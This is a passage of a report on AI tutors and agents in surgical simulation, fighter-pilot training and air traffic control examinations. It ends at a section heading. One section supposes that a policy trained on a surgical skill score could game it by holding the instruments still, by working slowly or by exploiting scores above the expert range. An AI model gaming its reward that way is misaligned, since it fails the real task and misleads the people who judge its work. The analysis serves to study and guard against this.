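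The team then tested it on 24 neurosurgical trainees whose recordings it had not learned from. Senior trainees averaged 0.26 and junior trainees −0.11, compared with 0.51 for the neurosurgeons. Year of training accounted for 31% of the variation between trainees.

Five more networks provide the coaching. Three estimate the aspirator force, forceps force and distance between the instrument tips that an expert would use at that moment. The team gets these estimates by giving the networks the student's current situation with the skill level set to 1. The other two networks estimate the risk of bleeding and of injury to healthy tissue. When the student differs from the expert level by more than one standard deviation for at least a second, the software plays one of six spoken instructions. Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues (2025) list all six in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human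 Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*, including "Keeping your instruments closer together will improve your performance." If a student makes several errors at once, a warning about healthy tissue comes first, then one about bleeding.

### The trials

Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) ran the first large comparison with human teachers, reported in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*. They randomly assigned 70 medical students to the Virtual Operative Assistant, to a senior resident who watched and advised over a video link, or to no feedback. The students did five practice operations and then the realistic one. The outcomes were the ICEMS score, which runs from −1 for novice to 1 for expert, and ratings on a seven-point scale by surgeons who did not know each student's group.

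By the fifth practice, the AI-tutored students had an average ICEMS score of 0.14, against −0.62 for those with an instructor and −0.56 for those with no feedback. The surgeons' overall ratings of the realistic operation were much closer, at 4.63, 4.40 and 3.86 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each test also favoured one form of teaching, because the AI tutor taught four of the 16 measures behind the ICEMS score, while the instructors taught all six categories on the surgeons' rating form. The AI tutor saved about 53 hours of instructors' time over 13 weeks.

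In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024) gave the instructors a better chance by having them teach in person. They analysed 97 students, who received ICEMS coaching, in-person teaching or only a report of their results after each attempt. ICEMS coaching produced the highest scores in the fifth practice. Students with an instructor pressed harder with the forceps than they had at the start, probably because the instructors could not see how much force the students were using.

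The group later tried combining the two. Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, analysed 87 students. ICEMS detected errors in all three groups: 30 students heard the software's instructions, 29 heard a resident read out the same words, and 28 heard a resident explain the problem in their own words.

The table shows the AI tutor's average lead over the human instructor in each trial. A negative number means the instructor's students did better. For 2025, the instructor is the resident who received the ICEMS alerts and chose their own words.

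| Trial | ICEMS score, fifth practice | ICEMS score, realistic operation | Surgeons' rating, realistic operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, remote instructor | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| 2024, instructor in the room | 0.33 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |
| 2025, instructor with ICEMS alerts | −0.26 | −0.20 | Not an outcome in this trial |

In 2024 the AI tutor's students had a clear lead in ICEMS score only on the practice task it had coached. On the realistic operation, the surgeons rated them well above the instructor's students for controlling bleeding, at 4.9 against 3.69, but not significantly higher overall. The realistic operation was harder and students' results varied more, so the trial may have been too small to detect a modest overall benefit. But the students may also have scored higher in practice partly because they learned how to raise the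 software's score on that task.

In 2025, even when residents only read out the software's exact words, their trainees scored 0.23 higher in the fifth practice than trainees taught by the software. Both groups got the same alerts and words, so the difference presumably came from having a person there or from how the residents spoke. In a sixth practice without feedback, the three groups did not differ significantly. One resident gave all the personalised teaching, so that group's result may partly reflect their teaching ability.

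In a follow-up analysis of the same students, Davidovic and colleagues found that students taught by the software pressed 1.68 times as hard with the aspirator as those given personalised teaching. Both groups had received alerts about excessive force. An instruction to press less hard seems to work better when someone adapts it to what the student is doing.

In *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (2026), Hanna, Gad and colleagues pooled four studies with 268 participants and concluded that the evidence does not support replacing instructors. AI tutoring raised surgeons' ratings by 0.20 points, but this effect came largely from one study with a high risk of bias, and it made no significant difference to ICEMS scores. *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills*, a 2026 review, reports that AI feedback improved needle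 handling in robotic surgery, helping trainees who started with lower scores. The McGill trials each tested medical students in a single session, so they cannot show whether the gains last or benefit patients.

### What the tutor could do with a robot

To operate, a robot must be told where to place and how to angle each instrument at every moment, how far to open the forceps, and when to switch on the aspirator. ICEMS supplies an overall score, two risks, and expert values for two forces and one distance. If it recommends keeping the instrument tips 5 millimetres apart and the forceps stay where they are, the aspirator tip could be anywhere on a sphere of that radius around the forceps tip, including inside healthy brain. The output does not show which of those points are in the tumour.

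In its current form, ICEMS could only adjust robot movements that a person or another system directs. If a surgeon were steering, for example, the robot could limit the force when it rose well above the expert value, or slow down when the risk of bleeding increased. That would be assistance or, at most, shared control.

To operate alone, the tutor would need a policy that chooses the movements. The simulator's recordings could help train one because they contain the positions of both instruments and the state of the tumour. The neurosurgeons behind ICEMS completed 83 recorded attempts, which is a reasonable start for imitation learning on one simulated operation. The trials added hundreds of attempts by students, each scored.

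A policy that worked in the simulator would still be far from ready to operate on a patient. The simulator's software stores the exact boundary between tumour and brain, and the practice version colours them yellow and white. A surgeon has to work out the boundary from scans and the look and feel of the tissue, sometimes through blood. The policy would need to do the same with a camera, decide when to stop cutting, and respond to a torn vessel. It would also need a robot that can measure forces on very soft tissue.

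The skill score would also have to change, because the simulator's measurements of bleeding and tissue removed are not available in an operating room. Software can estimate some kinds of skill from video. Hu and colleagues compared software estimates of skill in robotic suturing with a surgeon's scores. The correlation was above 0.8 for models trained on other attempts by the same person, but accuracy fell for people who were not in the training data. A robot that moves in ways no human surgeon does could be even harder to score.

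### Could the score serve as a reward?

None of the McGill studies used a skill score to train a policy. But in 2020 Mirchi and colleagues raised a similar problem for students when they asked whether users might learn to "cheat" the algorithm and only appear skilled.

A policy could pass the Virtual Operative Assistant's assessment without removing any tumour. Lower scores are better on all four of its measures, and none of them measures how much tumour is gone. A policy that brought the instrument tips together and held them still would apply no force, cause no bleeding and have no acceleration, so it would pass on all four unless the developer added a rule that some of the tumour had to be removed. The tutor doesn't need this rule for students because they know they are there to remove a tumour.

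Trainees would find it harder to get an undeserved high score from ICEMS, because its 16 measures include tumour removal and one of its instructions is to press harder with the forceps. But Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that trainees can use the instruments correctly without removing enough tumour, which the score may not reflect.

Training a policy to maximize its ICEMS score would also take it outside the range in which the score is meaningful. The neurosurgeons averaged 0.51, and the software allows scores above 1. The network learned only from people who were trying to do the operation properly. If a policy found an odd movement that scored 1.2, researchers would have no recordings of surgeons to help them judge whether it was good surgery or an error in the network.

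ICEMS produces five scores per second, or about 1,500 in a five-minute operation. If the reward were their sum, a policy that scored above zero could get a higher reward by working slowly. Averaging the scores would prevent this, but would not reward finishing the operation.

The students' results give some evidence of what happens when people practise against a narrow score. In the 2023 study, Fazlollahi and colleagues compared 23 students from the 2022 trial who were taught by the Virtual Operative Assistant with the 23 who had no feedback. They examined 180 measures, using 14 neurosurgeons as the standard. Fifty-two measures outside the curriculum changed significantly in the tutored group but not in the other group. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, but chance could account for only about nine changes among the 180 measures.

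The tutored students damaged less healthy tissue and reached the neurosurgeons' standard on this measure, although the tutor had never taught it. But by the end, their dominant hand, which held the aspirator, moved 6.5 millimetres a second more slowly than the untutored students' did, a gap of about half the neurosurgeons' average speed. They also removed tumour more slowly, because only the untutored students got faster at it with practice. That gap was about a third of the neurosurgeons' average rate.

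These students had probably become more careful, a sensible response for beginners to advice about force and acceleration. Surgeons who watched the videos without knowing which group each student was in gave them higher marks than the untutored students for economy of movement, so the study doesn't show that the tutor made them worse surgeons overall. However, improving four measures moved other parts of their technique away from the expert standard, after only four rounds of feedback and despite clear instructions to remove the whole tumour.

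A policy would probably drift much further, because it might practise for many thousands of rounds with the reward as its only instruction. The good side effects might not carry over either. Students who hold their instruments steadily tend to damage less tissue because of how human hands work, but a policy could learn to hold the forceps steady while the aspirator cut into healthy brain.

A developer could avoid much of this by rewarding the result of the operation directly. The simulator already measures the tumour removed, the healthy tissue lost and the bleeding. The skill score could then add a small reward that stops growing at the neurosurgeons' average. But someone would have to decide how much healthy tissue is worth losing to remove another cubic millimetre of tumour, and the answer depends on what that part of the brain does.

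Surgeons would also need to check the policy's operations without seeing its scores. In the 2024 trial, the ICEMS score correlated only weakly with surgeons' ratings (0.22), but the two surgeons' ratings also correlated only weakly with each other (0.26). A reliable check would therefore need more than two raters, or a rating form that leads to closer agreement between surgeons.

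## AI opponents for fighter pilots and the training aircraft they came to fly

The tutors at McGill can coach a student through an operation without being able to perform one. But to give a pilot any practice, the software controlling a simulated enemy aircraft has to observe the fight and choose how to fly, so it already contains a policy for part of a fighter pilot's job.

Between 2020 and 2026, AI systems went from beating a human pilot in a simulator to flying a real fighter jet against other aircraft. The best-documented American systems came from research on autonomous combat and made little use of recordings or simulators from pilot training. Chinese state media describe a more direct route, in which training opponents learn from the pilots they fight.

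### From scripts to learned opponents

Fighter pilots learn much of their trade by practising against someone who plays the enemy. Expert human opponents are expensive and scarce, according to *Despite AI imperfections*, a summary by Aptima, an American company that has studied AI opponents for the US Air Force. Simulators therefore also use computer-generated forces, which are aircraft controlled by software. Many follow a script. Trainees can learn the script and exploit it, and novices sometimes make mistakes for which it has no response. Instructors also have to control many aspects of these aircraft by hand to give pilots the practice they need, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024).

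To write a script, developers interview experts, turn the answers into a model of how a pilot decides, and program the model as a set of rules. This is slow, and knowledge can get lost at each step.

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a range of opponents, from very simple to expert, that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for a competition in 2019 and 2020. One, called Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. Another made small changes of height and speed at set times. A third, which APL compared to a novice pilot, chose a prepared response based on the state of the fight. For example, if an enemy closed in from behind, it could slow sharply so that the enemy overshot.

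APL's strongest opponent, AlphaMav0, had no script. It learned by reinforcement learning, through a method called self-play:

1. The newest version fights earlier versions of itself, which the software draws from a stored collection. It draws the stronger ones more often.
2. From time to time, the software calculates how many of these fights the newest version wins.
3. Once the share of wins is high enough, the software adds a copy of that version to the collection and makes the task more like a full dogfight, as a close-range fight between aircraft is known.
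4. Training continues against the enlarged collection.

The learner therefore always has opponents near its own level, and the mixture stops it from specialising in beating just one. The learner needs no recordings of human pilots.

Gorton and colleagues cite a survey of 25 pilots by Källström and colleagues. The pilots thought it essential that opponents behave predictably in basic training, and wanted challenging opponents only for practising procedures and complete missions.

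### AlphaDogfight

APL built its opponents for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The contest prepared the way for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to automate air combat and build pilots' trust in AI. Eight teams, from a four-person firm to large defence contractors, each had less than a year to develop a program, called an agent, that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

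In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023), Pope, Ide and colleagues explain the rules. An agent set the throttle and the aircraft's control surfaces 50 times a second. The simulation did not model bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose. The damage per second was

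$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

where d is the distance in feet. At 500 feet the damage was 1 per second, at 1,750 feet it was 0.5, and at 3,000 feet it fell to zero. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, and the fight was a draw if neither had lost after 300 seconds.

An untrained agent can learn little from this score because it may never point its aircraft's nose accurately enough to do any damage. Pope and colleagues, who competed for Lockheed Martin, used expert knowledge to write extra rewards for useful intermediate behaviour. DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards often encourage unintended behaviour, much as the McGill skill scores might. APL used self-play and gradually harder tasks instead.

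Lockheed Martin's agent had three flying policies, each trained separately for different situations. One specialised in getting behind the opponent. A fourth policy monitored the fight and selected which of the three should fly.

The finals took place on 18–20 August 2020. On the last day, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16 kills to 4. It then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. Banger flew with a virtual reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mostly with accurate shots as the two aircraft first passed each other. Banger lasted longer only in the fifth, after switching to more extreme manoeuvres.

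Heron's agent won five out of five against one pilot in an unfamiliar cockpit, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. But Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructors' course 5–0, so the result does not depend on Heron's agent alone.

A bigger limitation is that the simulator gave the agents their opponent's position, speed and orientation without any sensor error. DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. Aviation Today (2020) reported that a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast called the aim of Heron's agent "superhuman" but noted that nobody has such information in real combat. The cone is about 105 feet across at a range of 3,000 feet and only about 17 feet across at 500 feet, so a small error in the opponent's position could have spoiled the aim.

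The contest drew on pilot training mainly for its syllabus and its experts. DARPA chose dogfighting because pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before they can fly more complicated missions. Lockheed Martin designed its agent alongside active fighter pilots, and current and former pilots helped APL decide what the headset should display. But the simulator came from open-source flight software and, unlike simulators made for people, ran much faster than real time. Neither AlphaMav0 nor Lockheed Martin's agent learned from recordings of trainees.

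### A jet that can imitate other aircraft

The next step was to fly such agents on a real aircraft. Within days of winning, Heron began looking to put its software on drones, according to Janes, a publisher of defence news. The American defence company Shield AI bought Heron in 2021 and became a partner in ACE. ACE used the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

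The school teaches people to test aircraft, and the X-62A was useful because it could imitate the handling of many different ones. It does this in a continuous loop:

1. A computer reads the pilot's commands.
2. It uses a mathematical model of another aircraft to calculate how that aircraft would respond.
3. It moves the X-62A's own control surfaces to produce the same response.

The model in the second step needs only a stream of commands, from a person or from software. In TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead engineer for the X-62A's flight controls, explains that AI agents send commands as if to a simulated version of the jet. An agent trained in a simulator can therefore keep flying a simulated aircraft while the real one follows. The jet still needed an upgrade, finished in 2022, that added three software packages and much more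 computing power, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

The X-62A's ability to imitate other aircraft may also have reduced the transfer gap. For the first tests with AI agents, it imitated an ordinary F-16, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). This let engineers match the real jet's handling to that of the simulated aircraft on which the agents had practised. The weather and other pilots could still behave differently than in the simulator, and an official involved in the tests said live flights were critical for measuring the remaining differences.

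The aircraft also made the agent's mistakes less dangerous. A safety pilot on board can disconnect the agent at any time, and separate software limits how the jet can fly and helps it avoid collisions. Because these protections do not depend on the agent, the team could change the agent and fly it again within hours. In the terms used earlier, the safety pilot is an overseer, and the tests are supervised automation.

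### From simulated enemies to a crewed F-16

AI agents first flew the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. Across 12 flights, ACE's agents dogfought simulated enemies, while agents from a separate AFRL programme fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. The school's commandant called this the first use of machine-learning agents to control a fighter's flight path, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

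The ACE team had flown 21 test flights by September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the testing. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first in-air tests of an AI-flown F-16 against a human-flown one at close range.

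The team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attacks, and then had the two jets approach each other head-on. They came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights, and the agents broke none of the training rules that keep practice fights safe.

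Kohler does not report who won, so the tests show that an agent could manoeuvre safely around a human opponent in a real aircraft, but not that it fought better. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TWZ in 2024 that the company's AI fighter pilot won 99.9% of its engagements. The interview does not specify the opponents or how many of the fights took place in simulators.

In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat while agents responded to a simulated threat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight.

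### Students who trained the agent

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced Have Remy, a project much more closely tied to the Test Pilot School's teaching. *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (Lockheed Martin, 2026) describes how students at the school helped develop an agent that dodges missiles.

The students chose the situation the agent had to handle, then helped shape its training, which ran billions of simulated missions in a matter of hours. They also guided the agent's development on a detailed F-16 simulator and commented on software that checks whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. Finally, they flew with it on the X-62A for more than 100 test points, which are planned measurements under set conditions.

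The students mainly contributed judgement, choosing the task and assessing the results as an instructor would, while the agent practised in the simulator. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the agent learned by copying their flying. Have Remy also differs from an ordinary flying course because these students had come to learn how to test new aircraft technology, so their school would naturally help to develop autonomous aircraft.

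Lockheed Martin reports "robust" transfer from simulation to the real jet but gives no success rate. When engineers saw unexpected behaviour in flight, they recreated it in the simulator, changed the agent and sent an update to the aircraft, all within hours. The Aviationist, an aviation news site, notes that the announcement leaves unclear whether the team repeated this cycle or flew a single series of tests. It also suggests that the software could be used in Vectis, an uncrewed combat aircraft that Lockheed Martin is developing.

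The next tests, in April 2026, addressed the problem of perfect information. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. In a project called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. An agent used the sensor's live data to find and intercept a real T-38 jet, and flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*.

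A parallel project tested an agent from another supplier and stricter software limits on what an agent may do. The Air Force next plans to install a radar and modern data links on the X-62, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

### What Chinese state media report

The Chinese air force has described AI opponents that learn directly from its pilots. This section's accounts of the air force's training all come from state media, and no outside observer has confirmed how well the systems work.

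In June 2021, the military newspaper *PLA Daily* reported on Fang Guoyu, a pilot who had won an air combat contest and was practising against an AI opponent in a simulator. TWZ's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* gives the story as retold by *Global Times*, another state-run newspaper. Fang found the opponent easy to beat at first, but it collected data from every session and improved. Fang eventually beat it narrowly with a carefully planned tactic, but in the next session it used the same tactic to beat Fang.

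The report does not explain how the opponent learned the tactic. One fight is very little data for reinforcement learning, which usually takes many thousands of attempts. The developers could have trained the policy to imitate a recording of Fang's flight, added the tactic to a simulator and trained the policy with it overnight, or written a new rule. Any of these would fit the story, but they differ greatly in how much the system could learn without help.

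In the Janes article *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, Tate notes that the newspaper gave no details of the fights, though the context suggests close-range combat. Pilots from an unnamed brigade and unnamed research institutes had developed the AI opponent. TWZ found it unclear how widely the air force was using it.

By August 2026, the air force had connected ground simulators for three of its fighters, the J-20, J-16 and J-10C, to real aircraft in flight. Liang (2026) reports in the *Global Times* article *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training* that pilots on the ground can fly virtual fighters in the same battle as pilots in the air. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, told the newspaper that data from the real and virtual aircraft could support the development of AI pilots and help them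 move from following rules to learning from data. He did not say that anyone was already using the data this way.

Another state report, China Military Online's *空中对抗，飞来“数字战机”* (roughly, "digital fighters join the air battle", 2026), describes four real fighters against four flown from simulators. Two of the simulator pilots belonged to a different unit. The simulator side tried several new tactics, and afterwards a technician exported the simulator data so that pilots could review the fight.

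Such files would be good for imitation learning if they pair each pilot's actions with the situation at the time. Exercises that mix real and simulated aircraft could also help developers find where the simulators are wrong. But each fight adds only a few minutes of data per pilot, and a policy trained on the files would also learn any habits that pilots have only in simulators, where a crash does no harm.

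AI opponents had joined the exercises by November 2026. China Military Online's *虚实一体 数智赋能* (2026) reports on an exercise with real aircraft, simulators flown by people, and "digital troops" controlled by AI. The AI models train on large amounts of "combat data", presumably mostly from exercises, and develop new tactics on their own. A pilot said opponents were no longer limited to particular people and prepared scripts. The report describes a cycle in which the air force checks algorithms, tries them in virtual fights, then verifies the results with real equipment. It does not mention an AI agent flying a real fighter.

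Chinese military researchers have separately reported that an AI pilot beat a human in a real dogfight. According to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, they kept the agent's decisions independent of any particular hardware so that it could move easily between aircraft types. They saw the cost and danger of a crash as a major difference from simulator work.

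### Agents that cross between training and combat

The same software can serve as a training opponent and as a step towards an autonomous aircraft, and developers have moved it from each use to the other.

ALPHA, an American agent, began in training, as an attempt to improve the simulated enemies in a set of Air Force simulation software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL-Funded AI Beats Fighter Pilots in Simulated Dogfights*. After it beat experienced pilots, the project looked useful for controlling groups of uncrewed aircraft. ALPHA used fuzzy logic, in which the conditions of a rule such as "if an enemy is chasing and close, turn sharply" can be partly true. The software rates how true each condition is from 0 to 1, and in the usual version the lower rating sets the strength of the rule. If "chasing" rates 0.9 and "close" rates 0.4, the rule applies with a strength of 0.4.

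EpiSci, a small American company, competed in AlphaDogfight but did not reach the last four. It then adapted its agent to train pilots. The Batch's *Phantom Menace* describes a trial with Red 6, whose headset lets pilots flying real aircraft see virtual ones in the sky. Red 6's chief executive, a former Royal Air Force pilot, flew over southern California against a virtual Chinese J-20 controlled by EpiSci's agent.

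For this trial, EpiSci had to make the agent less aggressive. An EpiSci vice president said the agent "wasn't kill-at-any-cost" and that the company could limit it to behaviour useful for teaching beginners, while it still reacted to the pilot's tactics and mistakes. The Air Force planned to start testing the system for pilot training the following year. EpiSci also kept working on combat, and Kohler's 2024 account lists the company among ACE's industrial partners.

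The trial tested some of what a combat aircraft would need, since the agent ran on the small computer available on board and used live data from satellite navigation and motion sensors. But the enemy aircraft it flew existed only in software, so the agent did not have to find the human pilot's aircraft by radar or fly a real jet.

Aptima's work for AFRL was intended from the start to produce agents for both "training and operational applications" (Freeman, Watz and Bennett, 2019, *A testbed for developing & evaluating AI pilots*). The programme was called the Not So Grand Challenge because of its modest budget. Over two years, companies developed seven agents and tried them in more than 70 scenarios, which varied the aircraft's starting positions, weapons and fuel.

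Aptima scored the agents on 11 measures, including kills compared with losses, friendly fire, time within range of enemy weapons, and fuel use. No agent was best in every scenario, and each did well in some scenarios and badly in others. Each was also better at some tactics than others.

Aptima saw this as an advantage for training, because a beginner learns little from an opponent that always wins or always loses. The company proposed an automated "librarian" to choose an agent for each trainee. The simplest version would pick the agent that performed best in a given scenario. A second would use experts' predictions of which agent would help the trainee most, and a third would use a statistical model that updated its choices as the trainee's results came in. In *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees*, Aptima announced a four-year contract worth more than $5.2 million to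 develop the librarian. Nextgov's *Inside the Air Force Training Program* (2021) describes plans for AI advisers and trainers as well as adversaries.

The comparison measured how well the agents fought, since their developers had designed them to win. It did not test whether pilots who practised against them learned more.

The simplest librarian, software that always picks the strongest agent for the situation, could also help to build a combat pilot, because it does much the same job as the fourth policy in Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent. That job would be harder in combat. In a simulator, the instructor sets the scenario, so the software can be given it, but a combat aircraft would have to identify the situation from its sensors during the fight.

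### What an opponent still needs to learn for combat

A training opponent can take several shortcuts that a combat pilot cannot, the most useful of which is reading every aircraft's position from the simulator instead of searching for it. In combat, a pilot has to combine incomplete information from several sensors and decide when to use them, because switching on a radar can reveal the aircraft to the enemy. Half of the studies surveyed by Gorton and colleagues included weapons, but only a few covered when to use radar or defences such as flares. Fewer than half covered fights beyond visual range, which are becoming the norm as missiles and sensors reach further.

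HAVE HEAT shows that an agent can fly an intercept with real sensor data, but it tested only part of the problem. An infrared sensor gives off no signal, but it measures direction much better than distance. DefenseScoop does not say whether the T-38 tried to escape, and a real enemy might also use decoys or approach in a group.

Rules of engagement, which set out when a pilot may use force, are another gap. In AlphaDogfight, the only other aircraft was always an enemy, whereas a combat pilot may have to tell an enemy from an airliner or a friendly jet, and hold fire if orders do not allow an attack. ACE's agents followed training rules, such as a minimum distance or height, but engineers can express those as numbers. Writing a formula for whether an approaching aircraft intends to attack is much harder.

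Some of what an AI opponent learns may even be wrong for fighting on the pilot's own side. An American agent that plays a J-20 should fight as American instructors expect a Chinese pilot to fight. If it were moved to an American aircraft, it would still use those tactics. The Chinese report from November praises AI opponents for not being bound by load limits. If these include the aircraft's limits as well as the pilot's, some of the AI's manoeuvres would damage a real aircraft.

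A simulated opponent can also lose a fight without a real aircraft being lost. Heron's agent won the AlphaDogfight final despite losing 4 of the 20 decisive fights, but in combat against an enemy of that standard, the same record would mean losing one aircraft in five. A commander might accept that rate for lower-cost drones but not for crewed fighters. The Air Force plans to buy hundreds or even thousands of such drones to fly alongside its crewed jets.

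These drones would also have to work as a team. Fighter pilots fly in formation, divide up targets and protect each other, yet most of the studies in Gorton and colleagues' survey concern a single agent. Training several at once is harder because each agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a tactic that works with its partners early in training may fail later. DARPA had pairs of AI-controlled F-16s working together in simulation by March 2021, but the X-62A flights described above involved one AI-controlled aircraft at a time.

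DARPA's programme manager for AlphaDogfight hoped that AI would handle dogfighting while the pilot on board directed several aircraft. Removing people altogether was never DARPA's stated goal. An agent would still need approval to control a crewed jet in normal service. In 2024, the commandant of the Test Pilot School said that neither civil nor military authorities had a process for certifying machine-learning agents for systems critical to flight safety.

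## An air traffic control course used to examine machines

Regulators have long had a process for training and examining people, though they may lack one for certifying machine-learning agents. Researchers in Britain have tried part of this process on AI. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and NATS, which runs most of the UK's air traffic control. It began in 2021 as a five-year programme, according to CANSO's *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2021). The University of Exeter's launch notice, *Multi-million project will shape the future of sustainable aviation*, mentions both an AI air traffic control system and more efficient training for human controllers.

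The project rebuilt the first course that NATS gives new controllers and had the college's instructors examine AI agents on it. In the trials published so far, no agent has passed. The best agent met the standard in three of four subjects but failed on safety, even though it never let two aircraft come too close.

### Five months at the training college

The Area Basic course lasts five months. Trainees study subjects such as aviation law, weather and radio procedure in the classroom, and work through about 30 simulator exercises with an instructor. They control a fictional block of airspace called Medway, while another person plays the pilots and talks to the trainees. A radar screen shows the traffic, and trainees record their instructions on paper strips.

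Instructors grade six areas of competence:

- Safety means keeping aircraft apart.
- Controlling covers the use of accurate turns and well-timed climbs and descents to get each aircraft where it needs to go.
- Planning is the ability to look ahead and prepare for later traffic.
- Coordination means handing aircraft to the neighbouring block of airspace, or sector, at the agreed place and height.
- Communication covers correct and clear use of the radio.
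- Human factors include a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

UK law sets the requirements for the course, and the Civil Aviation Authority, the regulator, publishes more detailed objectives. NATS keeps a document that links each objective to a lesson or a test. A trainee who passes moves on to more advanced training but is not yet a licensed controller.

### Machine Basic Training

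Carvell, Thomas and colleagues describe how they adapted the course in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). They held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide which parts an agent should have to do, and called the result Machine Basic Training. Agents can run the practice exercises as often as their developers like, but the examination exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees.

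The examination consists of three half-hour exercises. An instructor watches each one, writes a report and grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then uses all the reports to decide whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor will usually forgive a small, isolated error but may fail a candidate who keeps repeating one. To pass, a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency.

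The exercises run on a digital twin, a simulator fitted to data from a particular real system, here the airspace controlled from the London Area Control Centre. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. It can also imitate the college's simulator. For a single sector, it can run at about 50 times normal speed, so a half-hour exercise takes about 36 seconds.

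### Hawk and Falcon

The team examined two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, discussing its practice runs with instructors and studying the college's training materials. The rules form a decision tree, in which the answer to each question leads to another question or to an instruction. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and the other is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising height.

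Falcon searches for good routes instead. It represents each flight as a series of points and heights. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe how it plans:

1. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for the most efficient route for it.
2. It identifies the other aircraft that this route could affect, and then any that those aircraft could affect in turn.
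3. It adjusts the plans of the whole group together. The search method tries many random variations, scores them, and concentrates the next batch around the best ones.

Both agents took the examination in January 2025. Hawk took it again in August, after its developers had revised the rules. The table shows the assessors' final grades, with "pass" for satisfactory and "fail" for unsatisfactory:

| Agent and trial | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
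|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit point and height a fixed condition of the search. It did worse than Hawk on controlling in the individual exercises because the most efficient route often differs from the orderly, repeatable one that instructors teach. Computing power was also a problem. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so it could keep up with an examination in real time. That agent then struggled with long-term planning.

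Hawk improved because its developers fixed faults that the instructors had described in their reports. In January, three aircraft failed to reach their agreed exit heights, one of them by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor added that Hawk had not tried to make this aircraft circle while it descended. The developers gave exit heights a higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed height. The assessor also criticised Hawk's short-term plans in the January report, so the developers made it detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. A score alone would have shown that Hawk was weak in these areas, but not what a controller would have done instead.

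The improvement may be partly specific to the test. Carvell and colleagues describe only three examination exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones twice. Before the second attempt, its developers had read detailed reports on its mistakes, even if they had not seen the exercises themselves.

When grading Hawk's planning, the assessor inferred that it was planning ahead because it positioned aircraft early. According to Procter and colleagues, however, Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction. Early positioning by a human trainee would be good evidence of an ability to think ahead in unfamiliar traffic, but in Hawk's case it shows that the rules produced well-timed moves in these exercises.

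### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

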